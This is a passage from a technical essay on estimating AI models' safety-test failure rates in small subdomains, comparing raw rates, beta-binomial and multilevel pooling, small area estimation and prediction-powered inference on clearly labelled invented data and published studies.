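where p̂ᵢ is the raw rate in subdomain i and p̂ is the overall rate. The result is 23.9, of which J contributes 6.9, F 5.0 and A 4.4. If all twelve true rates were equal, X² would average 11, its degrees of freedom (the number of subdomains minus one). Whether an excess of this size could be chance is a separate question, and here the calculation simply takes it as the best available measure of real differences.

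The next step converts the excess into an intra-subdomain correlation, ρ. This is the same quantity as in the design effect, but with subdomains as the groups. Under the model, the expected value of X² is approximately

11 + ρ × Σ(1 − nᵢ/N)(nᵢ − 1) = 11 + 239ρ

where N is the total number of items. Setting this equal to 23.9 gives ρ = 0.054. In the beta-binomial model, ρ = 1/(M + 1), so M is about 17.5. The true rates would then have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points.

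| Subdomain (invented data) | Failures / items | Raw rate | Weight on raw rate, n/(n + M) | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 9/40 | 22.5% | 0.70 | 18.7% |
| F | 5/20 | 25% | 0.53 | 18.0% |
| A | 3/10 | 30% | 0.36 | 17.3% |
| C | 1/10 | 10% | 0.36 | 10.0% |
| G | 2/20 | 10% | 0.53 | 10.0% |
| I | 3/40 | 7.5% | 0.70 | 8.3% |
| E | 1/20 | 5% | 0.53 | 7.3% |
| K | 2/40 | 5% | 0.70 | 6.5% |
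| L | 2/40 | 5% | 0.70 | 6.5% |
| B | 0/10 | 0% | 0.36 | 6.4% |
| D | 0/10 | 0% | 0.36 | 6.4% |
| H | 0/20 | 0% | 0.53 | 4.7% |

A's estimate is (3 + 1.75)/(10 + 17.5) = 17.3%, and J's is (9 + 1.75)/(40 + 17.5) = 18.7%, so J replaces A as the worst subdomain. J's raw rate is lower than A's, but J has four times as many items, so it keeps 70% of its distance from the average, while A keeps 36%. Among the safest subdomains, B, with ten passes, now has about the same estimate as K, with two failures in 40 items. H has the lowest estimate because it has twenty passes.

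If the model is right and M is known, shrinkage multiplies the average squared error by w. The RMSE falls from 9.2 to 5.6 percentage points with ten items, from 6.5 to 4.8 with twenty, and from 4.6 to 3.8 with forty, so the improvement is largest for subdomains with the fewest items.

The updated Beta distributions also give narrower intervals. A's 95% interval is about 6% to 33%, compared with 11% to 60% from Wilson's formula, and J's is about 10% to 30%. For B, the upper limit falls from 28% to 18%. All these intervals are somewhat too narrow because they treat the estimates of m and M as exact.

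### Domains, items and several AI models

Many safety tests, such as SORRY-Bench, group their subdomains into broader domains. Logistic multilevel models can handle this by working with log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are 0 for a rate of 50% and −2.2 for a rate of 10%. Each level of grouping adds a term:

log-odds of failure = overall level + domain effect + subdomain effect

The domain effects come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ_domain, and the subdomain effects from another with standard deviation σ_subdomain. Like M, these standard deviations control the strength of shrinkage, and a smaller standard deviation means stronger shrinkage. The model pulls each subdomain's estimate toward its domain's average and each domain's estimate toward the overall average.

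Grouping can therefore change the estimates a lot. Suppose A, F and J, with 17 failures in 70 items, made up one domain of the invented test, and the other nine subdomains, with 11 in 210, made up another. The model would then pull A's rate toward a domain average of about 24%, which would itself move somewhat toward the overall 10%. The evaluator must choose the groups before seeing the results, because grouping the worst subdomains together afterward would protect their high rates from shrinkage even if those rates were partly luck.

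When several AI models take the same test, the formula can include terms for the AI model, the subdomain, the combination of the two, and the individual item. The subdomain and item terms are shared, so every AI model's results help estimate them. If all the models often fail subdomain A's prompts, the subdomain term rises. If only one does, the extra failures raise the combination term, which represents a weakness specific to that model. With one AI model and one run per item, differences between items are indistinguishable from the randomness of individual runs.

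*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) introduces a framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting models of this kind. The software draws thousands of plausible sets of values for all the unknowns, including the σ terms, and summarises each subdomain by the average and range of its draws. Because σ varies between draws, the ranges include uncertainty about how much to shrink, which the simple calculation for the invented data leaves out.

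In their first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an estimated accuracy of 47% (95% interval 44% to 49%) on 1,257 coding questions and 84% (83% to 85%) on 6,768 reasoning questions. An average over all the questions would be close to the reasoning score because most of them test reasoning. The multilevel estimate of overall performance is midway between the two accuracies.

The second example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on two coding and two reasoning benchmarks, and the estimated differences are much the same as those from conventional t-tests. The formula gives each AI model its own domain and subdomain effects, so evidence that a benchmark is hard for one doesn't affect the estimate for the other. An evaluator who wants to share that evidence between models would need the shared subdomain terms described above.

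Luettgau and colleagues say their intervals are wider than conventional error bars and so protect against overconfidence, but their graphs compare 95% intervals with error bars of one standard error, which are about half as wide. The textbook 95% interval for the coding questions is 44% to 50%, almost the same as theirs, because shrinkage has very little effect with more than a thousand items.

Shrinkage should matter most for small tests, and Luettgau and colleagues recommend HiBayES for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. However, the smallest benchmark in those two examples has 257 questions. The third example uses GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI assistants, with ten runs of each task per model. Most tasks were either always solved or never solved, so success rates varied widely between tasks. A beta-binomial statistical model, which allows for this variation, fitted better than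 an ordinary binomial one. This supports using beta-binomial models for agent tests, but ten runs of one task are a different problem from ten items in a subdomain. None of the three examples checks estimates for small subdomains against known true rates.

The framework also treats two results as equivalent if one 95% interval lies entirely inside the other, which is risky for small samples. J's Wilson interval lies inside A's, so the two subdomains would count as equivalent under this rule, even though the data are consistent with a true rate near 60% for A and near 12% for J.

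### Ranges of priors

A Bayesian multilevel model also needs priors for m and M, and evaluators may disagree about them. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proposes HIP-LLM, a method in which the evaluator gives ranges for the settings of these priors. The method then reports the highest and lowest results that those ranges allow. Subdomains within a domain share a Beta distribution, as in the model above, but nothing is shared between domains. HIP-LLM can also weight subdomains by how often users are expected to send each kind of task.

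In one of their examples, an assessor believes that a model succeeds on 80% to 90% of tasks in a domain, with confidence equivalent to 30 to 100 observations. A simplified version for the invented data would let m vary from 10% to 20% and M from 30 to 100. A's estimate would then range from 11.8% to 22.5%, and J's from 13.6% to 21.4%. Readers can see how much each estimate depends on the prior, but they no longer get a single ranking, because J's range lies entirely within A's.

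Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated system with four subdomains and a known overall success rate of 58.6%. In the smaller of their two tests, the subdomains had between 100 and 1,000 items. With the correct usage weights, separate beta-binomial models with uniform priors missed the overall rate by 0.8 percentage points, HiBayES by 1.1, and HIP-LLM by between 0.4 and 1.2, depending on the prior. Pooling didn't improve accuracy here, but these samples were far larger than those in most safety categories. The comparison also measured error only in the overall rate, and pooling helps less with that than with the rates for individual subdomains.

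### Pooling similar prompts

Pooling can also work inside a subdomain, where several prompts may be versions of the same request. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) groups prompts automatically by meaning. The method converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and puts prompts with similar embeddings in the same cluster. All the prompts in a cluster share one success rate, with a uniform prior. The number of clusters is unknown, so the method tries many values and gives more weight to those that fit the results better. The overall estimate is the plain average of the cluster rates, so twenty rewordings of one attack count no more than a single unusual attack.

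The experiments used four sets of attacks from garak, a tool that scans language models for vulnerabilities. Each set had 36 to 64 prompts, and each prompt was run 25 times on each of two small models. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Clustering reduced the average error in cross-validated predictions by 4% to 73%. The clusters also closely matched hand-labelled groups.

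For one model and one kind of attack, the estimated success rate fell from 31% to 26%, and the interval around it narrowed from 22%–40% to 24%–28%. This narrowing is surprising because the method had found fewer independent samples, which would normally widen the interval. The interval narrowed because the calculation averages over the clusters in the test and doesn't account for other writers including different ones. It may suit those clusters, but it is too narrow for the true failure rate over all the attacks that the test represents. A shared Beta distribution for the cluster rates, like the one for subdomains above, would be one way to include this missing uncertainty.

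### Estimating how much subdomains differ

All these methods depend on the between-subdomain variance, which is hard to estimate from few subdomains. The twelve invented subdomains provide only twelve observations of how true rates vary, each with sampling error. Treating X² as a scaled chi-squared variable gives a rough 95% range of 3 to 240 for M. A's estimate is 25% at M = 3 and 11% at M = 240.

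The ranking also depends on M. At M = 10, the estimates for A, F and J are all exactly 20%. A is the worst of the three if M is below 10, and J is if M is above 10. The estimated M of 17.5 makes J the worst, but the data are also compatible with values below 10, which would leave A as the worst.

Sometimes the estimated variance is zero. In the invented test, this would happen whenever X² was 11 or less, because the calculation would give a ρ of zero or below, which evaluators normally set to zero. M would then be infinite. If A had two failures instead of three, F had three instead of five, and J had five instead of nine, X² would be 9.7. Every subdomain would then get the same estimate of 7.5%, even though A's raw rate was 20%. The intervals would also be far too narrow, as if all 280 items had come from a single subdomain.

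The estimate can be zero even when the true rates differ. For a test like JailbreakBench, with ten categories of ten items, a rough calculation suggests that this would happen about a quarter of the time if ρ were 0.054. Adding items to each category makes a zero estimate less likely, because X² then responds more strongly to real differences.

A prior on the spread of the true rates can prevent this collapse. In *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, Gelman (2006) shows serious problems with the inverse-gamma priors that statisticians had often treated as neutral. Gelman recommends a uniform prior on the standard deviation in general, and a half-t prior when there are few groups. A half-t prior is the positive half of a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails, so it favours moderate spreads but still allows large ones.

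*How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), a post on Gelman's blog, describes priors for methods that produce only a single best estimate of the spread. These priors keep the estimate above zero but let it come as close to zero as the data support. For fully Bayesian models, the post favours a half-normal prior with a scale of 1.

The scale of the prior matters a lot when data are scarce. The HiBayES example with two AI models uses half-normal priors with a scale of 0.1 on the log-odds, which put 95% of their probability on standard deviations below 0.2. When the average failure rate is 10%, that is less than two percentage points. The invented data suggest a standard deviation of about 0.8, but 280 items are too few to outweigh the prior. A rough calculation puts J's estimate less than one point above the overall average, compared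 with almost nine points above it in the beta-binomial model. The HiBayES example had hundreds or thousands of items per benchmark, enough to outweigh the prior, but an evaluator who used the same settings for a small safety test would erase most of the estimated differences between subdomains.

*Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) notes that priors favouring small variances can be useful when inferring large differences that aren't there would be a serious mistake. In safety testing, missing a real difference is usually the more serious mistake. A scale of 1 is therefore a better starting point than 0.1, since it easily allows the spread that the invented data suggest.

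## Small area estimation: adding outside information about each subdomain

Shrinkage toward a shared average makes sense if evaluators have no reason, before the test, to think one subdomain is more dangerous than another. But they often have relevant information. For example, they may have earlier models' results on the same items, or an AI judge's scores for thousands of responses that no person has graded. Small area estimation, a family of methods from survey statistics, uses this information to predict each subdomain's failure rate. It then pulls the subdomain's raw rate toward that prediction instead of toward the overall average.

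### The Fay-Herriot model

Robert Fay and Roger Herriot introduced the best-known version in 1979 to estimate average income in small places in the United States. The US Census Bureau has regularly used their model to estimate state and county poverty (Corral, Molina and colleagues, 2022, *Guidelines to Small Area Estimation for Poverty Mapping*), and the Department of Education uses those estimates to allocate federal money to school districts.

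The model has two parts:

raw rate = true rate + sampling error, with variance d

true rate = prediction + subdomain effect, with variance s²

The sampling variance d is the square of the standard error, and the model treats it as known. The prediction comes from a regression across all the subdomains, for example on the rate at which earlier models failed each one. The variance s² describes how far the true rates lie from these predictions. The resulting estimate is again a weighted average:

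estimate = w × raw rate + (1 − w) × prediction, where w = s²/(s² + d)

If the regression has no predictors, every subdomain gets the same prediction, and the method reduces to ordinary pooling.

For subdomain A in the invented data, an overall failure rate of 10% and ten items give d = 0.1 × 0.9 / 10 = 0.009. The beta-binomial calculation put the standard deviation of the true rates at about 7 percentage points, so s² is about 0.0049 and w is 0.35. With a prediction of 10%, A's estimate is 0.35 × 30% + 0.65 × 10% = 17%, almost the same as before. If earlier models failed A's items far more often than the other items, and a regression on their results predicts 25% for A, the estimate becomes 0.35 × 30% + 0.65 × 25% = 27%. If the prediction for J is still 10%, J's estimate is about 19%, so A again has the highest estimated failure rate.

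Keeping w at 0.35 makes the two cases easy to compare, but in a real fit w would fall as the predictions improved, giving the ten items less weight. For example, a predictor that explained three quarters of the variance between subdomains would cut s² to about 0.0012 and w to 0.12, and A's estimate would be 26%.

Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) estimate s² in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* by taking the squared gap between each raw rate and its prediction, subtracting d, and averaging over the subdomains. In the invented data, this gives a standard deviation of 6.7 points when every prediction is 10%. If the average is negative, they set s² to zero, so the estimates can all equal their predictions, just as pooled estimates can all equal the average. Twelve subdomains probably can't support a regression with more than one or two predictors.

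### When a subdomain has no failures

If the evaluator calculates d by putting the raw rate into p(1 − p)/n, a subdomain with no failures gets a d of zero, just as its textbook interval had zero width. The weight w is then 1, and the estimate stays at 0% whatever the prediction is. In the invented data, B therefore keeps its lucky 0% after only ten passes. A's d rises to 0.021, which cuts its weight to 0.19, so a prediction of 10% pulls its alarming raw rate down to an estimate of 14%.

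Corral and colleagues describe this problem in poverty surveys. In a small sample, everyone or no one may be poor, and the Fay-Herriot model can't be applied directly to an area with such a sample unless another method supplies the variance. The problem is common in safety testing, where a model with a true failure rate of 5% will pass all ten items on a test about 60% of the time.

One solution is to exclude areas with no observed cases when fitting the model. *Development of a small area estimation system at Statistics Canada* describes how the agency estimated unemployment in 149 cities in May 2016, using the share of residents who received unemployment benefits as the predictor. Nine cities had an estimated rate and variance of zero, and nine others had fewer than ten sampled people in the labour force. The agency excluded all 18 when fitting the model, then used the model's predictions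 as the estimates for those cities.

That is a poor choice for a safety test because failing an item can make a subdomain look safer. Without B, D and H, the three subdomains with no failures, the invented test has 28 failures in 240 items, or 11.7%. With no other predictor, those three would all get that estimate, while C, where the model failed one item in ten, would get about 11.1%.

A better solution is to smooth the variances, so that each d draws on more than one subdomain's results. For the remaining 131 cities, the Canadian statisticians fitted a second regression that predicted the logarithm of each variance from the city's population and benefit rate. They kept the direct variance only where the sample had more than 400 people in the labour force. They tolerated slight overestimates of the variance, but warned that underestimates would give users "a false impression of precision".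 By their calculation, the relative error of the final estimates never exceeded 20%, while the direct estimate for one city had a relative error of over 300%.

Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) use a simpler form of smoothing in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*. They assume that the variance is σ²/n in every group, with the same σ² for all groups, and estimate σ² as an average over the groups weighted by size. For the invented data, σ² is 0.082, so d is 0.0082 for every subdomain with ten items, and B moves from 0% to about 6%. The assumption is rough for failure rates. The variance of a single result is 0.02 when the true rate is 2% and 0.25 when it is 50%, so a shared σ² shrinks the safest subdomains too much and the most dangerous ones too little.

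The remedy that fits pass/fail items best is to model the counts themselves. A binomial model doesn't need an estimate of d, and treats ten passes in ten as an ordinary result. The evaluator can add the predictor to the log-odds formula from multilevel modelling:

log-odds of failure = overall level + slope × predictor + subdomain effect

Alternatively, the evaluator can replace the shared mean m in the beta-binomial formula with each subdomain's own prediction. For A, with a prediction of 25% and M = 17.5, this gives (3 + 4.4)/(10 + 17.5) = 27%, the same as the Fay-Herriot result. Converting each raw rate to log-odds and then smoothing it doesn't work, because the log-odds of 0% are minus infinity.

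### Prediction-powered inference

The Fay-Herriot model needs only one number per subdomain from outside. Auxiliary information can also exist for each item, and prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses it at that level. PPI applies when trusted grades are scarce but a cheap prediction of the grade, such as an AI judge's verdict, is available for every item:

PPI estimate = average prediction over all items + average of (grade − prediction) over the graded items

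The second term corrects the predictions for their average error, so the estimate stays unbiased even if the judge is too strict or too lenient.

Suppose we extend the invented data so that F's twenty items are a random sample of 200, with people grading only those twenty and an AI judge scoring all 200. People found failures in 25% of the twenty. The judge flagged 30% of the twenty and 20% of the 200. The PPI estimate is 20% + (25% − 30%) = 15%. It is lower than the raw rate of 25% because the judge's scores suggest that failures were more common in the twenty items than in the full 200.

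Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, give the variance of this estimate when N further items have predictions but no grades:

variance = (variance of predictions)/N + (variance of grade − prediction)/n

With many ungraded items, the first term is almost zero, so whether PPI helps depends on the second. For pass/fail grades, the variance of the difference is roughly the rate at which the judge and the human grader disagree. The variance of the grades is p(1 − p) at a failure rate of p, or 0.09 when p is 10%. At that failure rate, a judge that disagrees with the grader on 4% of items cuts the variance by more than half, but one that disagrees on 12% makes the estimate worse than the raw rate. PPI needs a much more accurate judge when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 2%, even a judge that agrees with the grader on 95% of items makes the estimate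 worse.

The tuned version, which survey statisticians call the generalized regression estimator (GREG), limits this damage:

GREG estimate = raw rate + λ × (average prediction over all items − average prediction over graded items)

A λ of 0 gives the raw rate and a λ of 1 gives PPI. For F, a λ of 0.5 would give 25% + 0.5 × (20% − 30%) = 20%. The best λ is the slope of a regression of the grades on the predictions, which is near zero if the predictions are useless. With the best λ, the variance falls by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between predictions and grades, so a correlation of 0.3 removes 9% of the variance and one of 0.6 removes 36%.

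Estimating λ also takes data. In *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) studied whether language models answered election questions differently when the prompt stated the user's race or party. They had 72 comparisons, each with 186 questions, of which people labelled 40. In a trial run using one AI model's scores in place of human labels, choosing λ separately for each comparison made the intervals too narrow at small sample sizes. Fixing λ at 1 improved coverage, so they used that value for the human data. Kawano and colleagues instead fit a single λ across all their subdomains, which should reduce overfitting.

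Emmenegger and colleagues also use the other comparisons to recalibrate the AI judge, learning how its scores relate to human scores, and then correct the result with labels from the comparison of interest. In the human study, this made the intervals narrower than PPI's. But they prove that in large samples recalibration can improve on tuned PPI only if the relationship is curved, because λ already accounts for any linear relationship. A judge that answers only pass or fail has two possible scores, and two points always lie on a straight line, so an evaluator who wants to recalibrate a judge needs it to give graded scores, such as a probability of failure.

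PPI and GREG both need items that have predictions but no trusted grades. If a subdomain has ten items and people have graded all ten, the average prediction over all items equals the average over graded items, so the correction is zero and both methods return the raw rate. They help when graders are scarce or when the evaluator can run a model on only part of a large item bank, but they can't make up for a bank that is too small.

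### Prediction-powered smoothing

Kawano and colleagues combine the two ideas in a method they call prediction-powered smoothing. The evaluator first calculates a GREG estimate and its variance for each subdomain, then uses these in the Fay-Herriot model in place of the raw rate and its variance. The auxiliary information can help at both steps, because predictions for individual items make the GREG estimate more precise and the subdomain's average prediction gives the model a better value to shrink toward. The average prediction can still help when people have graded every item.

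Their extended version adds domain effects, like those in the multilevel formula, to match the tree of categories that many benchmarks already have. If the broad categories don't differ beyond what the predictor explains, the estimated variance of these effects is near zero.

Li and Ignatiadis use a similar combination without a regression. They shrink each tuned PPI estimate toward the average prediction for the same group, and choose the amount of shrinkage by minimising an estimate of the total error. They tested this on groups of Amazon reviews, treating a fifth of each group as labelled. With an off-the-shelf language model as the predictor, the mean squared error (the square of RMSE), in thousandths, was 24.3 for raw averages, 10.6 for tuned PPI and 8.5 for their method. With a predictor trained for the task, their method's error fell to 3.3. Their estimates were closer to the truth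 than the raw averages in 71% of groups with the weaker predictor and 81% with the stronger one, and further from it in the rest.

### Tests on many small groups

Fogliato and colleagues ran the first broad test of these ideas on language models. They used four fairly small open models and more than a dozen question-answering datasets, each divided into topics or tasks. Most of the datasets tested knowledge or reasoning, but they also included Toxigen, which deals with toxic language. From each dataset they drew a sample in which topics could have as few as ten questions, estimated every model's accuracy on every topic, and compared the estimates with its accuracy on the full dataset. They repeated this 1,000 times.

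The regression used the wording of the topic, the models' confidence in their answers, and which model and task each result came from. On multiple-choice questions, the combined estimates had about 30% lower mean squared error than raw rates and about 20% lower than the regression alone. A 30% reduction in mean squared error lowers the typical error by about a sixth. The combined estimates' 95% intervals were about a fifth narrower than those for the raw rates. In most cases they contained the true value at least 90% of the time, so some of the narrowing came from lower coverage.

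Raw rates were the most accurate in one case, the text-generation tasks of BIG-bench. Their mean squared error was 0.0010, compared with 0.0016 for the combined estimates and 0.0195 for the regression alone. Most groups in this collection are large, so outside information could add little to the raw rates.

The model's identity and confidence were the most important predictors. Removing the topic's wording or the task made little difference, so for a given model the regression predicted much the same accuracy on every topic, which is close to ordinary pooling. Herlihy and colleagues also found that ordinary pooling did well. They estimated six performance measures for a system that predicts hospital readmission, in 32 groups of diabetes patients defined by race, age and gender. The evaluation sample had 5,000 patients, but nearly half the groups had fewer than 25.

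Herlihy and colleagues' own method is a regression with a term for each attribute, such as age, and another for each of the 32 groups. It penalises large coefficients, so a weak penalty gives the raw rates and a strong one gives all groups the same value. This method, James-Stein shrinkage and empirical Bayes pooling were all far more accurate than raw rates in small groups, and about equally accurate overall. The regression's advantage was its intervals, which were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and kept their stated coverage. The researchers knew of no standard way to build intervals for the other two methods.

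### How much outside information adds

Kawano and colleagues separate the effect of pooling from that of outside information. They estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 on 34 task types, using results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public record of how thousands of models answered the same questions. They calculated the true accuracy for each task type from the known results on all 9,324 questions. They drew 10% of the questions at random, about 27 per task type, and repeated this 100 times.

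They tried three kinds of auxiliary information: the answers of an earlier model specialised in maths, the answers of a small general-purpose model, and the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly. Their correlations with phi-4's own results were 0.31, 0.33 and 0.61, respectively. The table gives each method's RMSE in percentage points.

| Method | Maths model | General model | Share of earlier models correct |
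|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rate | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Pooling with no auxiliary information | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| PPI | 10.6 | 10.5 | 7.4 |
| GREG | 8.0 | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| Fay-Herriot on raw rates | 7.8 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| Prediction-powered smoothing | 7.5 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| Smoothing with category tree | 7.2 | 7.0 | 5.9 |

Pooling alone lowered the error only from 8.2 to 8.0 points, while the best combination lowered it to 5.9, nearly as accurate as raw rates from twice as many questions (5.5 points). The advantage shrank as samples grew, and with 30% of the questions, the error was 4.1 points for raw rates and 3.3 for the best method. Averaged over task types, every method's 95% intervals had between 93% and 95% coverage.

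Untuned PPI did worse than the raw rate with either single model as the predictor, as would be expected from the variance formula when a judge or predictor disagrees too often with the true result. Tuning fixed this, but tuned PPI was barely better than the raw rate. Using the average prediction for each task type in the regression generally gave the largest improvement.

How well a predictor matched phi-4's results on single questions was a poor guide to how much it helped estimate subdomain averages. The maths model and the general model had almost the same correlation with phi-4's results, but the general model's averages helped far more. Unlike phi-4, the maths model did well on maths and badly on following instructions. In safety testing, an earlier model that its developer had trained heavily against only a few kinds of harm could mislead in the same way. The share of many earlier models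 that failed an item is probably a safer predictor than any one model's results.

Pooling alone probably helped less here than on the diabetes data because s² is larger relative to d. The readmission system's false negative rate, for instance, showed no detectable variation between patient groups, and an average is a good prediction when groups barely differ. Accuracy probably differs a great deal between tasks as unlike as maths problems and instruction-following. If phi-4's true accuracies had a standard deviation of 20 points, a raw rate with an error of 8.2 points would keep a weight of about 0.86, and pooling would change the estimate little. In the invented data, the standard deviation is 7 points and the raw rate for a subdomain with ten items has an error of 9.5 points, so it keeps a weight of only 0.35 and pooling changes the estimate a lot.

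### Choosing an estimator without knowing the truth

An evaluator with one sample can't check which method came closest to the true averages. Kawano and colleagues propose a cross-validation score for choosing between methods and test it on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated 68,371 responses from 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100. They divided the responses into 63 groups by model and type of conversation, and estimated each group's average rating from a 10% sample, or about 108 ratings per group. An AI judge predicted every rating for about six dollars. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.40 with individual ratings, but when averaged by group, they had a correlation of 0.93 with the groups' average ratings.

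The score works as follows. The evaluator splits the sample into five parts, fits each candidate method on four of them, and compares its estimates with the raw averages in the fifth. A simple score of this kind is far too high, because the held-out averages have large sampling errors of their own. Subtracting the scatter between the parts removes some of this excess. But all five parts come from the same sample, so if the sample as a whole is unlucky, every held-out average tends to be off in the same direction. Methods that stay close to the raw averages then look better than they are. The last step corrects for this:

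final score = adjusted score − d + 2 × covariance(raw average, candidate's estimate)

The correction adds d for the raw average, where the covariance equals d, and subtracts d for a method that ignores the sample, where the covariance is zero.

In the sample that Kawano and colleagues describe in detail, the score ranked all seven candidates in the correct order. The top candidate was smoothing without the category tree, using the judge's scores and some facts about each response as predictors. Over repeated samples, this method had an RMSE of 1.5 rating points, against 2.5 for raw averages. The category tree improved the estimates when the judge's scores were the only predictor but made them worse when the other facts were also available.

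Part of that gain came from one unusually helpful predictor, which was whether the participant had picked the response over its rivals. Participants gave the responses they picked an average score of 82, against 54 for the rest. Few safety tests have a predictor so closely tied to the result.

Over 100 samples, ordinary cross-validation chose methods just as well as the new score did, but the new score estimated the size of the error more accurately. Its estimate of the chosen method's RMSE averaged 1.07 times the true value, compared with 4.0 times for ordinary cross-validation and 2.6 times for splitting the budget evenly between two independent samples. The new score can still be well off in a single sample. In the detailed example, it put the chosen method's error at 1.1 points when the true figure was 1.5. It may not work as well with ten items per subdomain, because each of the five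 parts would have only two items and the correction would need a value of d for subdomains with no failures.

### Raw rates, pooling and outside information compared

Raw rates suit subdomains with hundreds of items, and they are the only one of the three methods in which other data never affects a subdomain's result. Pooling reduces error most when items are few and the true rates are close together. Outside information helps when the true rates are far apart but predictable. It requires a predictor that tracks the differences between subdomains. It also requires a random sample of items, because Kawano and colleagues show that a biased sample undermines these estimates too.

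PPI and GREG are designed to give a valid interval in each subdomain, whereas shrinkage is designed to reduce the total error over all of them. Emmenegger and colleagues prefer not to shrink because it can make the interval for any single task unreliable. Kawano and colleagues report good coverage for smoothing, but this is an average over task types, so coverage for an unusual type could be below 95%.

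Almost all of this evidence concerns accuracy or satisfaction, not rare safety failures. Accuracy on a mixed set of tasks is often far from 0% and 100%, so most samples contain both right and wrong answers. Kawano and colleagues removed a task type on which phi-4 answered every question correctly. They also left a task type out of the error figures whenever its sampled answers were all right or all wrong, which excluded fewer than one of the 34 task types in an average sample. The same rule would exclude three of the twelve subdomains in the invented safety test. The reported gains are therefore weak evidence about the clean subdomains that make up much of a typical safety report. An evaluator should use a binomial model for those subdomains and not expect the same improvement.

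The table applies the three approaches to five of the invented subdomains, using the beta-binomial formula with M = 17.5. The predictions from earlier models are also invented.

| Subdomain (invented data) | Failures / items | Raw rate | Pooled toward 10% | Prediction from earlier models | Pulled toward prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3/10 | 30% | 17.3% | 25% | 26.8% |
| F | 5/20 | 25% | 18.0% | 12% | 18.9% |
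| J | 9/40 | 22.5% | 18.7% | 15% | 20.2% |
| B | 0/10 | 0% | 6.4% | 3% | 1.9% |
| D | 0/10 | 0% | 6.4% | 20% | 12.7% |

B and D have identical results, but their final estimates differ by almost eleven percentage points because earlier models did badly on D's items and well on B's. The higher estimate for D is a sensible warning if the new model resembles its predecessors. But if its developer has since fixed the weakness, the estimate penalises the model for other models' failures, and ten passes are too few to outweigh them. The estimate can also understate a new weakness, which is more dangerous. If the new model had one in B, the estimate would start from a prediction of 3%, and a single failure in ten items would raise it only to 5.5%. Evaluators should therefore publish the raw counts and predictions alongside the estimates, so that readers can see how much of each estimate comes from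 the model under test.

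## When pooling hides a dangerous subdomain

Suppose a developer holds back any model with a failure rate above 20% in some subdomain. In the invented data, the raw rates for subdomains A, F and J are all above 20%. After pooling toward the overall average, their estimates are 17.3%, 18.0% and 18.7%, so the model passes. That may be the right outcome, since small samples often produce high raw rates by chance. But pooling may also have hidden a subdomain whose true failure rate is above 20%.

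### The objection, premise by premise

Shrinkage is designed to reduce the average error across subdomains, not necessarily the error in each one. The James-Stein theorem applies only to the total error, and Fogliato and colleagues judged their estimates by the squared error averaged over all subgroups. Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2020), in *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, write that researchers who shrink their estimates "prioritize favorable group performance over protecting individual performance".

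The second premise, that safety decisions depend on the worst subdomain, is mostly right. If a model helps with 40% of malware requests, accurate estimates for the other eleven subdomains don't make it safer to release. The premise is weaker for someone who only wants to know whether a new version is safer overall.

The third premise is that pooling underestimates the failure rate of a subdomain whose true rate is unusually high, especially when that subdomain has few items. With the values fitted to the invented data (an average failure rate of 10% and a prior strength M of 17.5), a subdomain with a true failure rate of 40% would get an estimate of 31% on average from forty items, but only 21% from ten.

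All three premises hold, but how much they matter depends on how common such subdomains are. With ten items and these settings, the pooled estimate has a lower RMSE than the raw rate whenever the true rate is between about 3% and 32%. The fitted Beta distribution puts only about one subdomain in a hundred above 32%, so if the fit is right, pooling is worthwhile. But that figure depends on the assumed shape of the distribution's tail, which twelve subdomains are far too few to check.

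### Intervals that miss the outliers

The interval around a pooled estimate often doesn't include the true rate of an exceptional subdomain. The table shows how often a 95% interval contains the true rate of a subdomain with ten items, using the same fitted values.

| True failure rate | Coverage of the pooled interval |
|---|---|
| 10% | over 99% |
| 20% | 89% |
| 30% | 62% |
| 40% | 37% |

Wilson's interval, which uses only the subdomain's own results, would contain a true rate of 40% about 98% of the time.

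Average coverage hides this problem. If a test had twelve subdomains of ten items each, eleven with a true failure rate of 10% and one with 40%, the pooled intervals would have an average coverage of about 95%. But the interval for the dangerous subdomain would miss its true rate in almost two out of three samples. Fogliato and colleagues also averaged coverage over subgroups, so their good results don't show that the intervals work for unusual subgroups.

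Average coverage can fail too. A standard 95% interval extends 1.96 × √(wd) on either side of the pooled estimate, where d is the sampling variance and w is the weight on the raw rate. Armstrong and colleagues show that if the true values don't follow the normal distribution the method assumes, average coverage can be as low as 74%. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often large errors can occur, gives the same limit. If the method uses the right mean and variance, the average squared error is wd whatever the distribution's shape, so at most 1/1.96², or 26%, of the errors can exceed 1.96 × √(wd). The potential loss of coverage grows with shrinkage, so it is greatest for small subdomains.

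Their solution is a wider interval that keeps average coverage at 95% or more for any distribution with the estimated variance. This protects against a wrong assumption about the distribution, but it still guarantees coverage only on average. Armstrong and colleagues don't guarantee 95% coverage for every individual value because, with normal errors, an interval that did so could be at most about 15% shorter, in expectation, than the ordinary interval around the raw estimate. In their application, which estimated how US neighbourhoods affect children's later incomes, the wider intervals were still only 12% to 25% as long as the ordinary ones. Most of that gain in precision was therefore possible only without a guarantee for each neighbourhood.

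### Grouping by category

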